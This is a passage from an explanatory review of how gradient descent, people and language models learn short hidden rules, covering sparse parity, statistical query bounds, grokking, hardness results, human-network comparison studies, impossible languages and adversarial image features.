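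Gradient descent needs many more examples because it favors the relevant inputs only slightly. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the label y is the product of the three hidden bits a, b and c. A hidden unit's weight on an input changes in proportion to the average of y times that input, taken over the examples that activate the unit. For the input a, the product y × a equals b × c, because a × a = 1. For an irrelevant input d, the product y × d is a × b × c × d. A unit with random weights on all 50 inputs typically has a correlation of the order of 1/50 with any product of two bits, and of the order of 1/2,500 with any product of four. The average is therefore larger in magnitude for the three relevant inputs, by about 1/50, so their weights change slightly more than the others.

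An average over m random examples has an error of about 1/√m, so getting the error down to 1/50 takes about 2,500 examples. For k hidden positions among n, the gradient's push is about n to the power of −(k − 1)/2, so the number of examples needed is about nᵏ⁻¹, up to constant and logarithmic factors. In work by Kou and colleagues, a simple variant of SGD learns sparse parity with about this many examples.

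Networks learning sparse parity seem to make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly. Barak and colleagues observed this in 2022, as Paren recounts, and traced it to a slight difference between the gradients on the weights of relevant and irrelevant inputs. This difference gradually changes the weights for a long time without affecting the error.

The gap between the methods grows quickly with k. If ten positions count instead of three, there are about ten billion candidates, and 40 examples usually leave only one. Gaussian elimination still needs about 60 examples, but the corresponding figure for gradient descent, 50⁹, is about two quadrillion.

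### Learning from noisy averages

A better choice of network can't fully avoid this problem, because the limit applies to all methods that learn only from averages. Michael Kearns described such methods in 1998. His statistical query learner chooses a quantity between −1 and 1 that depends on an input and its label. Instead of seeing individual examples, it receives the average of this quantity over all inputs, with an error of up to τ. The gradient's component for each weight is an average of this kind, so it counts as one query.

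The lower bound for parity takes five steps:

1. Suppose the rule is one of M parities. Any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero.
2. Every query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part of the form y × g(x), where g(x) lies between −1 and 1. The part that ignores the label has the same average whichever parity is true. The learner can therefore learn something only from the average of y × g(x), which is the correlation between g and the true parity.
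3. Since the parities are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of their correlations with g add up to at most 1. (This is Pythagoras's theorem in many dimensions.) So at most 1/τ² of the parities can have a correlation with g larger than τ.
4. Suppose the learner receives the answer that would be right if this correlation were zero. For all the other parities, that answer is within the permitted error. The query has ruled out at most 1/τ² candidates.
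5. In the worst case, then, the learner needs about M × τ² queries to find the rule.

If the averages come from m examples, τ² is about 1/m, so the number of queries times the number of examples must be at least about M. For three positions out of 50, M is 19,600. One unit with 50 incoming weights makes 50 queries per step, so learning the rule in one step would take at least about 400 examples. For k positions out of n, the same division gives a minimum proportional to nᵏ⁻¹. This agrees with the bound for learners of this type in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025). A network that has more units or trains for longer makes more queries and may need fewer examples.

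Paren's networks were well within this limit. When 11 of 22 bits count, there are only 705,432 candidates, so with 80,000 examples the bound requires just nine queries. By comparison, there are about 10²⁹ candidates when 50 of 100 bits count.

If any subset of 50 positions might count, there are 2⁵⁰ parities, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Even if each query averaged over a million examples, the learner would need over a billion queries, and each additional position doubles that number. Kearns proved that no statistical query learner can learn all parities efficiently. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that this theorem applies to gradient descent on the full dataset. Abbe and colleagues extended it to SGD when the batches are large enough and the precision of the gradients is limited.

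However, ordinary SGD doesn't quite fit Kearns's description. In the proof, an opponent chooses the errors to be as unhelpful as possible, whereas the errors in SGD come from the random choice of examples. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) point out in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* that this difference sometimes matters. Other researchers have built a network that learns parities with SGD, although it looks nothing like the networks people normally use.

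Barzilai and Shamir therefore proved a separate bound for ordinary SGD. When the gradient contains almost no information about the rule, the errors dominate and the weights move at random. With d inputs, the weights then have a correlation of only about 1/√d with the direction needed to learn the rule, or 0.01 for 10,000 inputs. Barzilai and Shamir showed that this description is roughly right for many kinds of network, as long as a few huge gradients don't dominate training. As a result, SGD on two-layer networks can't learn certain periodic functions, the counterpart of parity for continuous inputs, from any reasonable number of examples.

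Flatness also explains the difficulty in the networks that Furman and colleagues studied, which combine their inputs by multiplication in a branching tree. Furman and colleagues proved that, under a condition that keeps the weights small, the error has no local minimum at a wrong rule, so a network with a wrong rule can always reduce its error by some small change to its weights. For parity on n inputs, though, the error is nearly flat around the half-learned solution. Moving the weights a small distance r away from it reduces the error by at most about r to the power of n/2. With 50 inputs and r = 0.1, that is 10⁻²⁵, which is far too small to guide gradient descent.

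### Rules with stepping stones

Many rules that depend on several bits together are much easier than parity because some of the bits are informative individually. Take the function

a + a×b + a×b×c

where each bit is +1 or −1. The bit a has a clear correlation with the output, so gradient descent finds it quickly. Once the network represents a, the product a × b is only one bit away, and after that so is a × b × c. Abbe and colleagues called this the staircase property. Paren describes it as a necessary and almost sufficient condition for SGD to learn a function of a few bits with a two-layer network.

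Leap complexity extends this idea to every rule on bits. Each rule can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products like the one above. A rule's leap is the largest number of new bits that any product introduces when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase has leap 1, and parity over three bits alone has leap 3. By the calculation for sparse parity, a rule with leap L should need about nᴸ⁻¹ examples, with a minimum of about n. With 50 bits, that means about 50 examples for the staircase and 2,500 for parity, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

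Shepard's six types have the following leaps, with s = +1 for squares, c = +1 for black objects and z = +1 for large ones:

| Type | Sum of products | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| I | s | 1 |
| II | s×c | 2 |
| III | (s + c + s×z − c×z) / 2 | 1 |
| IV | (s + c + z − s×c×z) / 2 | 1 |
| V | (s + s×z + s×c − s×c×z) / 2 | 1 |
| VI | s×c×z | 3 |

Gradient descent should find Types III, IV and V more easily than Type II when there are many irrelevant features. The students in the 1994 study found Type II easier, but they had only three features to consider, so they didn't have to search for the relevant ones. With 50 features, people might also find Type II harder than the other three.

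The choice of examples can provide partial clues that the rule alone does not. Suppose each of the 50 bits is 1 only a quarter of the time instead of half. The label is then 1 with probability 5/8 when one of the three hidden bits is 1, and 3/8 when that bit is 0. The other 47 bits don't affect the label's probability, so checking the bits one at a time reveals the rule. Daniely and Malach showed in 2020, as Paren notes, that networks can learn parities when the inputs are uneven in ways like this.

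Revealing part of the answer during training can also help a model learn a rule. Amani and colleagues gave a language model strings of 16 bits and asked for 16 pairs of bits in return. The first bit of each pair could be anything. The second had to be the parity of that free bit, the corresponding input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. A random answer has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being entirely correct. The researchers trained the model on 1,024 worked examples and then rewarded it for correct answers, but it learned only the format. When they revealed most of a correct answer at first and gradually revealed less, the model learned the task in under 700 rounds of training.

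Their explanation is that with everything but the last pair in place, the model succeeds about half the time by guessing. It can then learn that changing the free bit changes the next bit. That leaves a parity of two unknown bits instead of three, which takes about n examples to learn instead of n².

### Addition with meaningless symbols

The best-known case of a network finding a short rule after a long delay is addition modulo 97, which works like a clock with 97 hours, so 60 + 50 gives 110 − 97 = 13. Researchers at OpenAI reported training a small transformer on this task in January 2022, as Quanta Magazine recounts in *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*. The network saw pairs of symbols, each with a third symbol as the answer, and was not told that the task was arithmetic or that 5 comes before 6. It had to fill in the entries it had not seen in a table of 97 × 97 = 9,409. Shuffling the symbols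 would make no difference to the network, but a person would face a grid of unfamiliar signs with about 10¹⁵² ways to match them to numbers.

At first the network memorized the training data. Its error on that data fell almost to zero while its error on new pairs increased. People normally stop training at this point, but a member of the team went on vacation and forgot to turn the network off. When the others checked, its accuracy on new pairs had reached 100%. The team called this delayed generalization "grokking". They found that the network had internally arranged the 97 numbers in a circle.

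Neel Nanda and colleagues later worked out what a similar network was calculating. It represents each number a by the cosine and sine of an angle, A = 360° × a / 97, and does the same with b. It then combines them using the rules

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

which give the position of the sum on the circle. For 60 and 50, the angles are about 222.7° and 185.6°. They add up to 408.2°, which is the same direction as 48.2°, the angle for 13. The remainder comes out right automatically, because going once around the circle brings you back to where you started.

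Each possible answer can then be scored by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle of the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbors score 0.998, so a small inaccuracy could lead to the wrong answer. A second circle on which consecutive numbers are 20 places apart solves this problem, because those neighbors score only about 0.27 there.

Other networks learn different methods for the same task. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology named one of these methods "pizza". It finds the line halfway between the two numbers' directions and reads off the sum from that line. About 40% of the methods the team's networks learned were versions of the clock or the pizza, and the team couldn't interpret the rest. Networks can therefore implement a one-line rule in several quite different ways, and a network that gives only correct answers may be using a method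 that nobody recognizes.

Networks that grok can also learn the correct answers despite errors in their training data. A team at the University of Maryland put random errors into the training answers. The network first memorized the errors, but after it grokked, it gave the correct answers even for the mislabeled pairs.

Nanda attributes the delay to the network building two mechanisms at once. Memorizing is quicker to learn but takes more of the network's capacity, since every example needs its own entry. The general method develops more slowly, but regularization, a mild penalty on complexity during training, gradually favors it until the network discards what it memorized.

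Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, attribute the delay to gradient descent moving much faster in some directions than in others. Their simplest example has one feature that determines the label and an irrelevant one with a very small variance, say 0.001. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on the useful feature gets halfway to its final value in under seven steps, but a starting weight on the irrelevant feature takes about 7,000 steps to halve. The training examples are all far from the boundary between the classes, so the leftover weight soon stops causing mistakes on them. The test examples lie closer to the boundary, and the network keeps getting them wrong until the leftover weight is almost gone.

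They then changed gradient descent so that it moves at the same speed in every direction. The network generalized after only a few passes through the data on modular addition, and it generalized much sooner than usual on sparse parity. This is stronger evidence than the simple example because people had observed the delay on these tasks. The delay seems to depend more on the training method than on the rule.

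### Short rules that stay out of reach

Researchers have proved that some short rules are too hard to find in a reasonable time, even when the examples determine them. But many of these proofs depend on assumptions that could be false.

| Rules | Learners that fail | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Parities over any subset of n bits | Those that see only noisy averages | Nothing unproved |
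| Certain periodic functions | Ordinary SGD on two-layer networks | Nothing unproved, but the data and network must meet technical conditions |
| Long parities with some wrong labels | All efficient learners | That this problem is hard |
| Functions that a network with one hidden layer can compute on bits | All efficient learners | Standard assumptions of cryptography |
| Pseudorandom functions | All efficient learners | That such functions exist |

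The Exponential Time Hypothesis is not in the table, although many other hardness results relied on it. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of n yes-or-no values meets a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for this takes a time that grows exponentially with n. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time as

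2 to the power of O(n log log n / √log n).

This is only slightly better than exponential. If the constant hidden in the O is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still about 97% of n.

Some bounds on learning did depend on a version of the hypothesis, including one for formulas that use only AND and OR. Brunner and colleagues show that many such bounds still hold in a slightly weaker form under a conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It rules out running times of 2 to the power of n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms don't contradict it. The refutation doesn't affect Kearns's theorem or Barzilai and Shamir's bound, because neither used the hypothesis. The new algorithms are also much too slow to contradict the assumptions of cryptography, which concern polynomial-time algorithms.

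Noisy parity is harder to learn because each wrong label makes an equation false. If 10% of the labels are wrong, 50 equations are all correct only about once in 200 attempts. For 50 bits, a computer can keep trying new sets of examples. For 1,000 bits, the chance that all the equations are correct is about 1 in 10⁴⁶. Sparse parities remain manageable because a computer can still try every choice of three positions and keep the one that fits best. Nobody has proved that long noisy parities are hard to learn, but cryptographers assume they are and have built encryption methods on that assumption. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a central open question whether the assumption follows from more basic ones, as it does for a closely related problem.

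Even functions that a small network can compute may be impossible to learn efficiently. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2025), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, cite a 2009 result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. That result allows any distribution of inputs, including the hardest ones, so it doesn't conflict with the success of such networks on ordinary data.

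Pseudorandom functions are the extreme case. Anyone who has the secret key can compute them quickly, but their outputs look like coin flips to everyone else. Suppose the rule is "the first bit that this cipher produces from the input with key K", where K has 128 bits. Someone who knows the cipher can write the rule in one line plus the key, and about 140 examples usually leave only one possible key. But if the cipher is pseudorandom, no efficient method can predict new labels noticeably better than chance, since doing so would distinguish them from coin flips.

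## People and networks given the same examples

Experiments on Shepard's objects and calculations about gradient descent used different tasks, so comparing them can only suggest that people and networks differ. Studies that gave people and machines the same task provide better evidence.

### Interesting pairs

Networks usually need far more examples than people, so comparing the raw numbers reveals little about which rules suit which learner. In *Can We Distinguish Machine Learning from Human Learning?*, Bier, Kantor and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing the order of difficulty instead. One rule is harder than another for a learner if the learner needs more rounds of practice, on average, to learn it. Two rules form an interesting pair if the one that is harder for people is easier for the machine. Suppose people need 10 rounds for rule A and 40 for rule B, while a network needs 90,000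 for A and 20,000 for B. The pair is interesting because B is harder for people and A is harder for the network.

The sequence of examples can make a rule easier or harder to learn, so researchers need to average over many sequences. They can reset a network after each attempt, but they need a new person for each human attempt, which can mean hundreds of participants. Bier and colleagues prefer to score how well people play, because people may describe one rule and follow another.

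Bier and colleagues gave people Bongard problems, puzzles in which they see 12 drawings and have to work out what separates the ones on the left from the ones on the right. Over 95% of people solved a puzzle about triangles and circles, and 76% solved one about threes and fours, although the "threes" included a triangle, three lines and a shape with three notches. In another puzzle, only 36% noticed that every shape on the left narrowed in the middle. The narrowing is geometrically simple, and a computer can find it from the curvature of the outline. Bier and colleagues think the other two puzzles were easier because people already had categories such as "circle" and "three". These results are only about people, but they suggest that a simple visual property without a common name could be harder for people to find than for a machine.

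### The Game of Hidden Rules

Several of the same researchers then helped build a game for finding such pairs. The Game of Hidden Rules has a six-by-six board with a bucket at each corner. Pieces in four shapes and four colors appear in random squares, and the player has to clear the board by moving them into the buckets one at a time. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts which piece. Rejected pieces go back to their squares. Some rules depend only on a piece's shape, color or position, while others also depend on the player's earlier moves.

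Pulick, Menkov and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules*, tested each rule on about 25 people, who played three to seven boards. The researchers counted a rule as learned once a person made ten correct moves in a row. They also tested two reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Each algorithm attempted every rule 50 separate times, with one playing 4,000 boards per attempt and the other 60,000.

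The researchers tested four main rules and looser versions of each:

| Main rule | Looser version | Effect of loosening on people | Effect on both algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each shape has its own bucket | One shape can go anywhere, or each shape has two buckets | Not clearly harder | Easier |
| Each piece goes in the nearest bucket | Pieces from two quarters of the board can go anywhere | Not clearly harder | Easier |
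| Alternate between the bottom-left and top-right buckets | Alternate between either bottom bucket and either top bucket | Harder | Easier |
| Go clockwise around the four buckets | Two of every four moves are free | Harder | Easier |

People found the four main rules about equally hard. Only one of the six comparisons between pairs of rules showed a reliable difference, with alternating harder than using the nearest bucket. With 25 people per rule, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. The algorithms all showed the same, much clearer order of difficulty. Using the nearest bucket was easiest, followed by alternating and then clockwise, and shape was much harder than the other three.

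The difficulty of the shape rule surprised the researchers, who blame the way they encoded the board. They gave the algorithms a separate input for each shape in each square, so a star in one square shared no input with a star in the next. An algorithm with this encoding more or less has to learn where stars go separately for each of the 36 squares.

The two sequence rules produced the reversals. Each of the two looser versions of the clockwise rule was harder for people and easier for the algorithms than the original. Pulick and colleagues suggest that people test ideas about the rule and need rejections to eliminate the wrong ones. Under the clockwise rule, a piece in the wrong bucket comes straight back. On a free move, every bucket works, so success can seem to confirm a mistaken idea.

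The result for people is more convincing than the result for algorithms. Someone moving at random would make ten correct moves in a row about once in a million tries under the main rules and roughly once in a thousand under the looser sequence rules, so luck should have made the looser rules look easier for people. For the algorithms, the researchers counted total mistakes. A player who moves at random averages three mistakes per correct move under the clockwise rule, but three per two correct moves when half of the moves are free. The algorithms would therefore have made fewer mistakes under the looser rules even if they had learned no faster.

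Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, trained transformer players on 18 rules of this game and encoded the board in two ways. One was a set of maps, each showing where a particular shape or color appeared. The other was a list of the pieces, with the shape, color and coordinates of each. Clearing the board in reading order was easier than filling the buckets in a fixed order with the maps, but harder with the list. Removing pieces in a fixed order of colors or shapes was among the hardest tasks with either encoding.

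A reversal between people and one machine may therefore come from the format of the machine's examples. People see a picture of the board, in which a star looks the same wherever it is.

### One network for each person

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues matched people and networks more closely in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026). They taught 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad, and trained a separate small network on each person's exact sequence of 240 trials. The bugs differed in body pattern, antennae and wings. The sorting rule was Shepard's Type V, in which one feature, such as the wings, gives the right answer for six of the eight bugs and the other two are exceptions.

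The first group saw regular bugs and exceptions mixed throughout. For the second group, the share of exceptions rose gradually from zero to half, and for the third it fell from half to zero. The researchers then worked out from the answers at a final test which strategy each learner was following:

| Order of training | People: rule and exceptions | Networks: rule and exceptions | People: rule only | Networks: rule only |
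|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 44% | 41% | 30% | 40% |
| Exceptions increase | 65% | 51% | 22% | 19% |
| Exceptions decrease | 19% | 29% | 57% | 58% |

People and networks both started with the simple rule. In the first block of mixed training, people got only 44% of the exceptions right, which is worse than guessing, because many applied the rule to bugs that broke it. Accuracy on the exceptions also fell below chance in all 63 networks with mixed training. Introducing the exceptions gradually helped both people and networks learn them.

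Rubruck and colleagues sorted the learners at each stage by which of five strategies they used, then compared the shares of people and networks using each strategy. On average, the shares for people and for networks with the same order of training differed by 9.1 percentage points. When the researchers randomly shuffled the networks among the three groups, the average difference rose to 12.0 points, and none of the 5,000 shuffles gave a difference as low as 9.1. The order of examples therefore affects people and networks in similar ways, but matching them by order removes only about a quarter of the difference. Because the comparison is between groups, it doesn't show that a person and the network given the same trials used the same strategy.

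The networks resemble people partly because the researchers chose the learning rate and amount of noise that best reproduced people's average accuracy, and assumed that the networks answered at random on some trials. The benefit of introducing exceptions gradually is more robust, since it appeared in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise that they tried.

The one clear difference was that gradual introduction also made people better at the regular bugs, while it made the networks slightly worse at them. The networks' decline disappeared when they all finished with the same mixed block, so they had probably just adjusted to the many exceptions at the end of training.

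A second experiment, with 1,027 people, showed that earlier learning changes which rules are easy to learn. Some participants first practiced a rule about one feature on different bugs, while others practiced a rule about how two features combine. Both groups then learned the task with exceptions. Gradually introducing the exceptions raised the share of people who learned the full rule from 42% to 79% after one-feature practice, but only from 51% to 73% after two-feature practice. The networks' accuracy on exceptions improved by 5.1 percentage points after one-feature practice and 1.8 points after two-feature practice.

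Rubruck and colleagues examined the networks' hidden units to find out why. After one-feature practice, the units' responses to the eight bugs varied almost entirely along a single direction. A feature that a network has learned to ignore barely affects its hidden units, so the gradients that could restore its influence are weak. When the researchers froze the hidden units, the type of practice no longer affected the benefit of gradual introduction. They can't do the same test on people, but people's reaction times are consistent with a similar explanation.

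### Features that people overlook

People can overlook a visible feature for a long time after learning that it doesn't matter. Rubruck and colleagues cite experiments in which color was irrelevant to a visual judgment at first but later predicted the right answer perfectly. Participants could go through hundreds of trials without noticing the change. Networks with weak gradients for a discarded feature should have similar trouble, so this finding alone doesn't distinguish people from networks.

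In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) taught made-up categories such as "modi" to 24 children aged five to seven and to a convolutional network, a type designed for images. Each category was defined by size, shape or surface pattern. The learners saw six pairs of objects, with labels for one, three or all six pairs, and then had to pick out members of the category from new objects.

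Some sets of pairs made the defining feature easy to isolate. For instance, a modi and a non-modi would differ only in size. In the confusing sets, they also differed in other ways, and two modis could share a color that had nothing to do with the category. The table gives the scores, averaged over the three amounts of labeling:

| Defining feature | Children, clear pairs | Network, clear pairs | Children, confusing pairs | Network, confusing pairs |
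|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 86% | 90% | 55% | 100% |
| Shape | 97% | 67% | 88% | 58% |
| Pattern | 98% | 82% | 79% | 88% |

With confusing pairs, size still completely determined the category, but the children did little better than guessing, while the network made no mistakes. Shape was easiest for the children and hardest for the network. The children could see the difference in size, and "the large ones" is a simple idea, but they seem to have ranked it low among the possible rules.

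For unlabeled pairs, the researchers told the network whether the two objects belonged to the same category, while the children only heard "Look at these!" This difference doesn't easily explain the reversal, because the children still did badly on size when every pair had a label. The choice of words might explain part of it, since children tend to apply new nouns to things of the same shape. Qiu and Leong recommend testing adjectives for categories based on size or pattern. The network's trouble with shape may also partly reflect its lack of earlier training on other images, and they leave testing networks with such training for future work.

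### Longer formulas

Feldman found that people have more trouble with rules whose shortest formulas are longer, and the same is true of language models. In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, four models from 2024 had to work out the meaning of "bnik" from 20 examples. In one example, someone with 3 of 10 apples doesn't have "bnik of the apples". The models then judged a new case, where guessing would get 50% right.

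As the shortest formula for "bnik" grew from one operator to five, accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Google's Gemma 2-9B and from 90% to 74% for Alibaba's larger Qwen2-72B. The correlations between formula length and accuracy were strong (−0.85 to −0.96), but each is based on just five averages, and the one for Qwen2-72B narrowly missed statistical significance. Language models also learn from human writing, so they may have picked up people's preferences from it.

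Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik taught networks that started from random weights the meanings of quantifiers, including "at least 4" and "at least 6 or at most 2". The first is monotone, meaning its answer changes only once as the number rises, while the second changes from true to false and back. The networks learned both, but they learned the monotone one faster, which fits the bias of random networks toward less sensitive rules. A 2026 study by Ramotowska, van Maanen and Szymanik found that monotonicity also affects how adults learn made-up quantifiers.

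Formula length explains only part of this agreement. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik found that, across a wide range of quantifiers, monotonicity was much more closely related to ease of learning than to formula length. People and networks may therefore agree on which quantifiers are easy without having the same built-in operators.

### Impossible languages

Some short rules seem to be missing from every human language. English puts a verb's ending on the verb itself, as in "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." A language could instead put the ending four words later, which would give "He clean his very messy bookshelf s." Many linguists think people cannot acquire languages with such counting rules in the normal way. Noam Chomsky attributes this to an inborn bias toward rules based on phrases. In 2023, he and his colleagues wrote that language models learn possible and impossible languages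 "with equal facility". If these claims about people and models were both right, networks would easily learn a whole family of short rules that people don't.

The human evidence doesn't fully justify the word "impossible". Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, point out that migration and contact between peoples also affected which languages exist today. Adults in experiments are influenced by the languages they already speak, and raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical. Musso and colleagues (2003) studied made-up rules for placing a negation or marking agreement by counting words. Linguists cite that work as evidence that the brain processes counting rules differently from real grammar. But people can understand and apply a rule such as "four words after the verb", and a difference in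 processing doesn't show that they can't infer such a rule from examples.

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the claim about models. They trained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on English text and on altered versions of it, repeating the training five times for each text. They then measured how well the models predicted new sentences. Reversing the word order loses no information, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on English and on reversed English. If a model does worse on the reversed text, the reason is how it learns. Randomly shuffling the words in each sentence, however, destroys information.

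The models learned normal English most efficiently. They did worst on the random shuffles and next worst on languages with a fixed but arbitrary word order for each sentence length. In a separate test of verb endings, the models that had learned the normal position reacted more strongly to errors than the models that had learned a counting rule. Kallini and colleagues examined the models' internal workings and found that they had still developed modular mechanisms for the counting rules.

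*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) later found large gaps with the same kind of model. The final prediction error was 0.83 for natural language, 1.63 for a version with a parity-based negation rule and 1.81 for a reversed version. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) got a different result in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, which extended the method to nine languages and six alterations. GPT-2 learned the real language better in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would produce. It usually did better on the real language when the alteration swapped neighboring words, but in only two of nine cases when the alteration reversed whole sentences. There was also no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages, since Russian and Italian were harder for the model than all the impossible versions of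 the other languages.

The test in that study counts only which language came out ahead, so a near-tie matters as much as a large gap, and most of the learning curves almost coincided. The computing time that Ziv and colleagues report suggests that they did one training run per dataset, in which case chance could have decided many of the near-ties. They also used different text, a different way of splitting it into words and a different learning-rate schedule from the 2024 experiments. They admit that these choices could have changed the results, but argue that a real preference for human languages shouldn't depend on them.

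Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, read even the 2024 results as support for Chomsky. They note that GPT-2 learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English. The random shuffles had no word order to learn, and the fixed shuffles amounted to a separate random language for every sentence length. This is a good objection to using those shuffles as evidence of humanlike bias, because a learner without any particular preference for human grammar would also struggle with them. (The program that produces the fixed shuffles is short, but only because a random-number generator supplies the word orders.)

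The counting experiments have another weakness, which the linguist Tim Hunter pointed out in 2025. In the control language, the ending comes directly after the verb, while in the counting language it comes several words later, so the models may have had trouble with the distance rather than the counting. A fairer control would put the ending after a whole phrase, which human languages can do. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, explain that Hunter's reanalysis doesn't settle whether models find counting harder than phrase-based rules at the same distance.

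Leivada and colleagues also question the use of probabilities to measure grammar. They gave eight language models sentences with reversed words, such as "a glass of water cold", and grammatical sentences with odd meanings, such as "a glass of cold laptops". The models assigned even lower probabilities to the odd sentences than to the ungrammatical ones, so a low probability alone doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical. This objection applies less to the 2024 experiments, which compared versions of the same text and tracked how quickly models learned them.

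Bowers and Mitchell wrote their criticism in response to Futrell and Mahowald, who were both on the 2024 team and had argued that the biases of language models align with human language. In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald describe language models as useful model systems that don't replace linguistic theory. They consider which languages models learn well a subject for further research. They count the learning of patterns unlikely in human language among the models' present shortcomings, but object to treating such shortcomings as permanent. To reduce them, Kallini and Potts suggest limiting models' memory for long sequences of words, which is nearly perfect in many language models. This might bring the models' preferences closer to people's.

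The 2024 experiments are good evidence against the claim that models learn everything equally easily. But the languages a model learns more easily may not be the ones people do, and the later results make it doubtful that ease of learning in GPT-2 separates human languages from impossible ones. Both sets of experiments mostly used small versions of GPT-2, so their results may not hold for the much more capable models of 2026. Neither set tested people, so the results can't show which of these grammars people would fail to infer.

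### Where the biases agree and part

People and networks learn most alike on small, clearly defined problems. Both use a single feature before learning exceptions, have more difficulty with longer formulas, and learn monotone quantifiers more easily than non-monotone ones. Earlier practice can also make a useful feature harder for both to learn.

People and networks differ more in which features they try first and how they learn from feedback. Children look for shape where a network finds size, and adults have trouble with sequence rules that reject too few wrong moves. These differences are real but depend heavily on details such as how a game board is encoded or whether a noun is used. People could also easily understand and apply the rules involved. None of these experiments gave people and networks a long list of unnamed features and asked them to find a hidden combination such as sparse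 parity, where the theory predicts that both would struggle.

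## Patterns in images that networks use and people do not see

A digital photograph is a long list of unnamed features. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as cats, dogs and trucks, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. People see ears and whiskers in a cat photo, but a network receives only the numbers, and it can reduce its error by using any combination of them that predicts the label.

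More than a decade ago, researchers discovered that they could change a network's answer by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice. They keep the network's weights fixed, calculate how its score for a wrong class would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and shift each pixel in the direction that raises the score. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that really do predict the label. Many researchers had thought of them as malfunctions caused by too little training data or by the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

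### Useful but fragile

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, and features scaled to average zero, a feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0,

which means that it tends to be higher for one class than for the other. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after an opponent has made the most harmful small change to every image. A feature that is useful but not robust is a non-robust feature.

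An invented example shows how a feature can be both accurate and fragile. Suppose each of the 3,072 numbers lies between 0 and 1 and averages 0.01 above its usual value in pictures of cats and 0.01 below it in pictures of dogs, with independent random variation of 0.2. A single number identifies the animal only 52% of the time, but the sum of all of them identifies it 99.7% of the time. Lowering every number in a cat picture by 0.02, about five of the 256 brightness levels, gives it the sum of a typical dog picture. Real pixels vary together, so real patterns are more complicated. But such a sum, like the majority rule over many features, can be stated briefly and is probably hard for people to infer.

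### Training on labels that look wrong

To find out whether real photographs contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks like a mistake:

1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way.
2. For each training image, they picked one of the ten classes at random and altered the pixels slightly to make the network assign the image to that class. If the alteration were spread evenly, it would change each number by a little over two brightness levels.
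3. They labeled the altered image with the chosen class, so a picture that people see as a dog might have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

In another version, the new label depended on the old one, so every cat might be labelled "deer" and every dog "frog". The table gives accuracy on ordinary photographs, including results for a reduced version of ImageNet, a much larger collection.

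| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In one experiment, CIFAR-10 images were altered so that a trained network gave them randomly chosen labels. A new network trained on the altered images and those labels got 63.3% of ordinary photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing. The training images labeled "cat" showed cats, trucks, frogs and everything else in about equal numbers, but they shared the alteration that made the first network answer "cat". If the alteration exploited only a quirk of that network, the new network would have learned to look for something that ordinary photographs don't contain, and it would have done no better than guessing. Ordinary photographs of cats must therefore already contain some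 of the same pattern.

With shifted labels, the visible content of the training images perfectly predicts the wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would label ordinary cats "deer" and get every test image wrong. The ordinary test photographs are therefore a conflict set, meaning inputs on which two candidate rules give different labels. The network gave the label that matches the imperceptible pattern on 43.7% of them.

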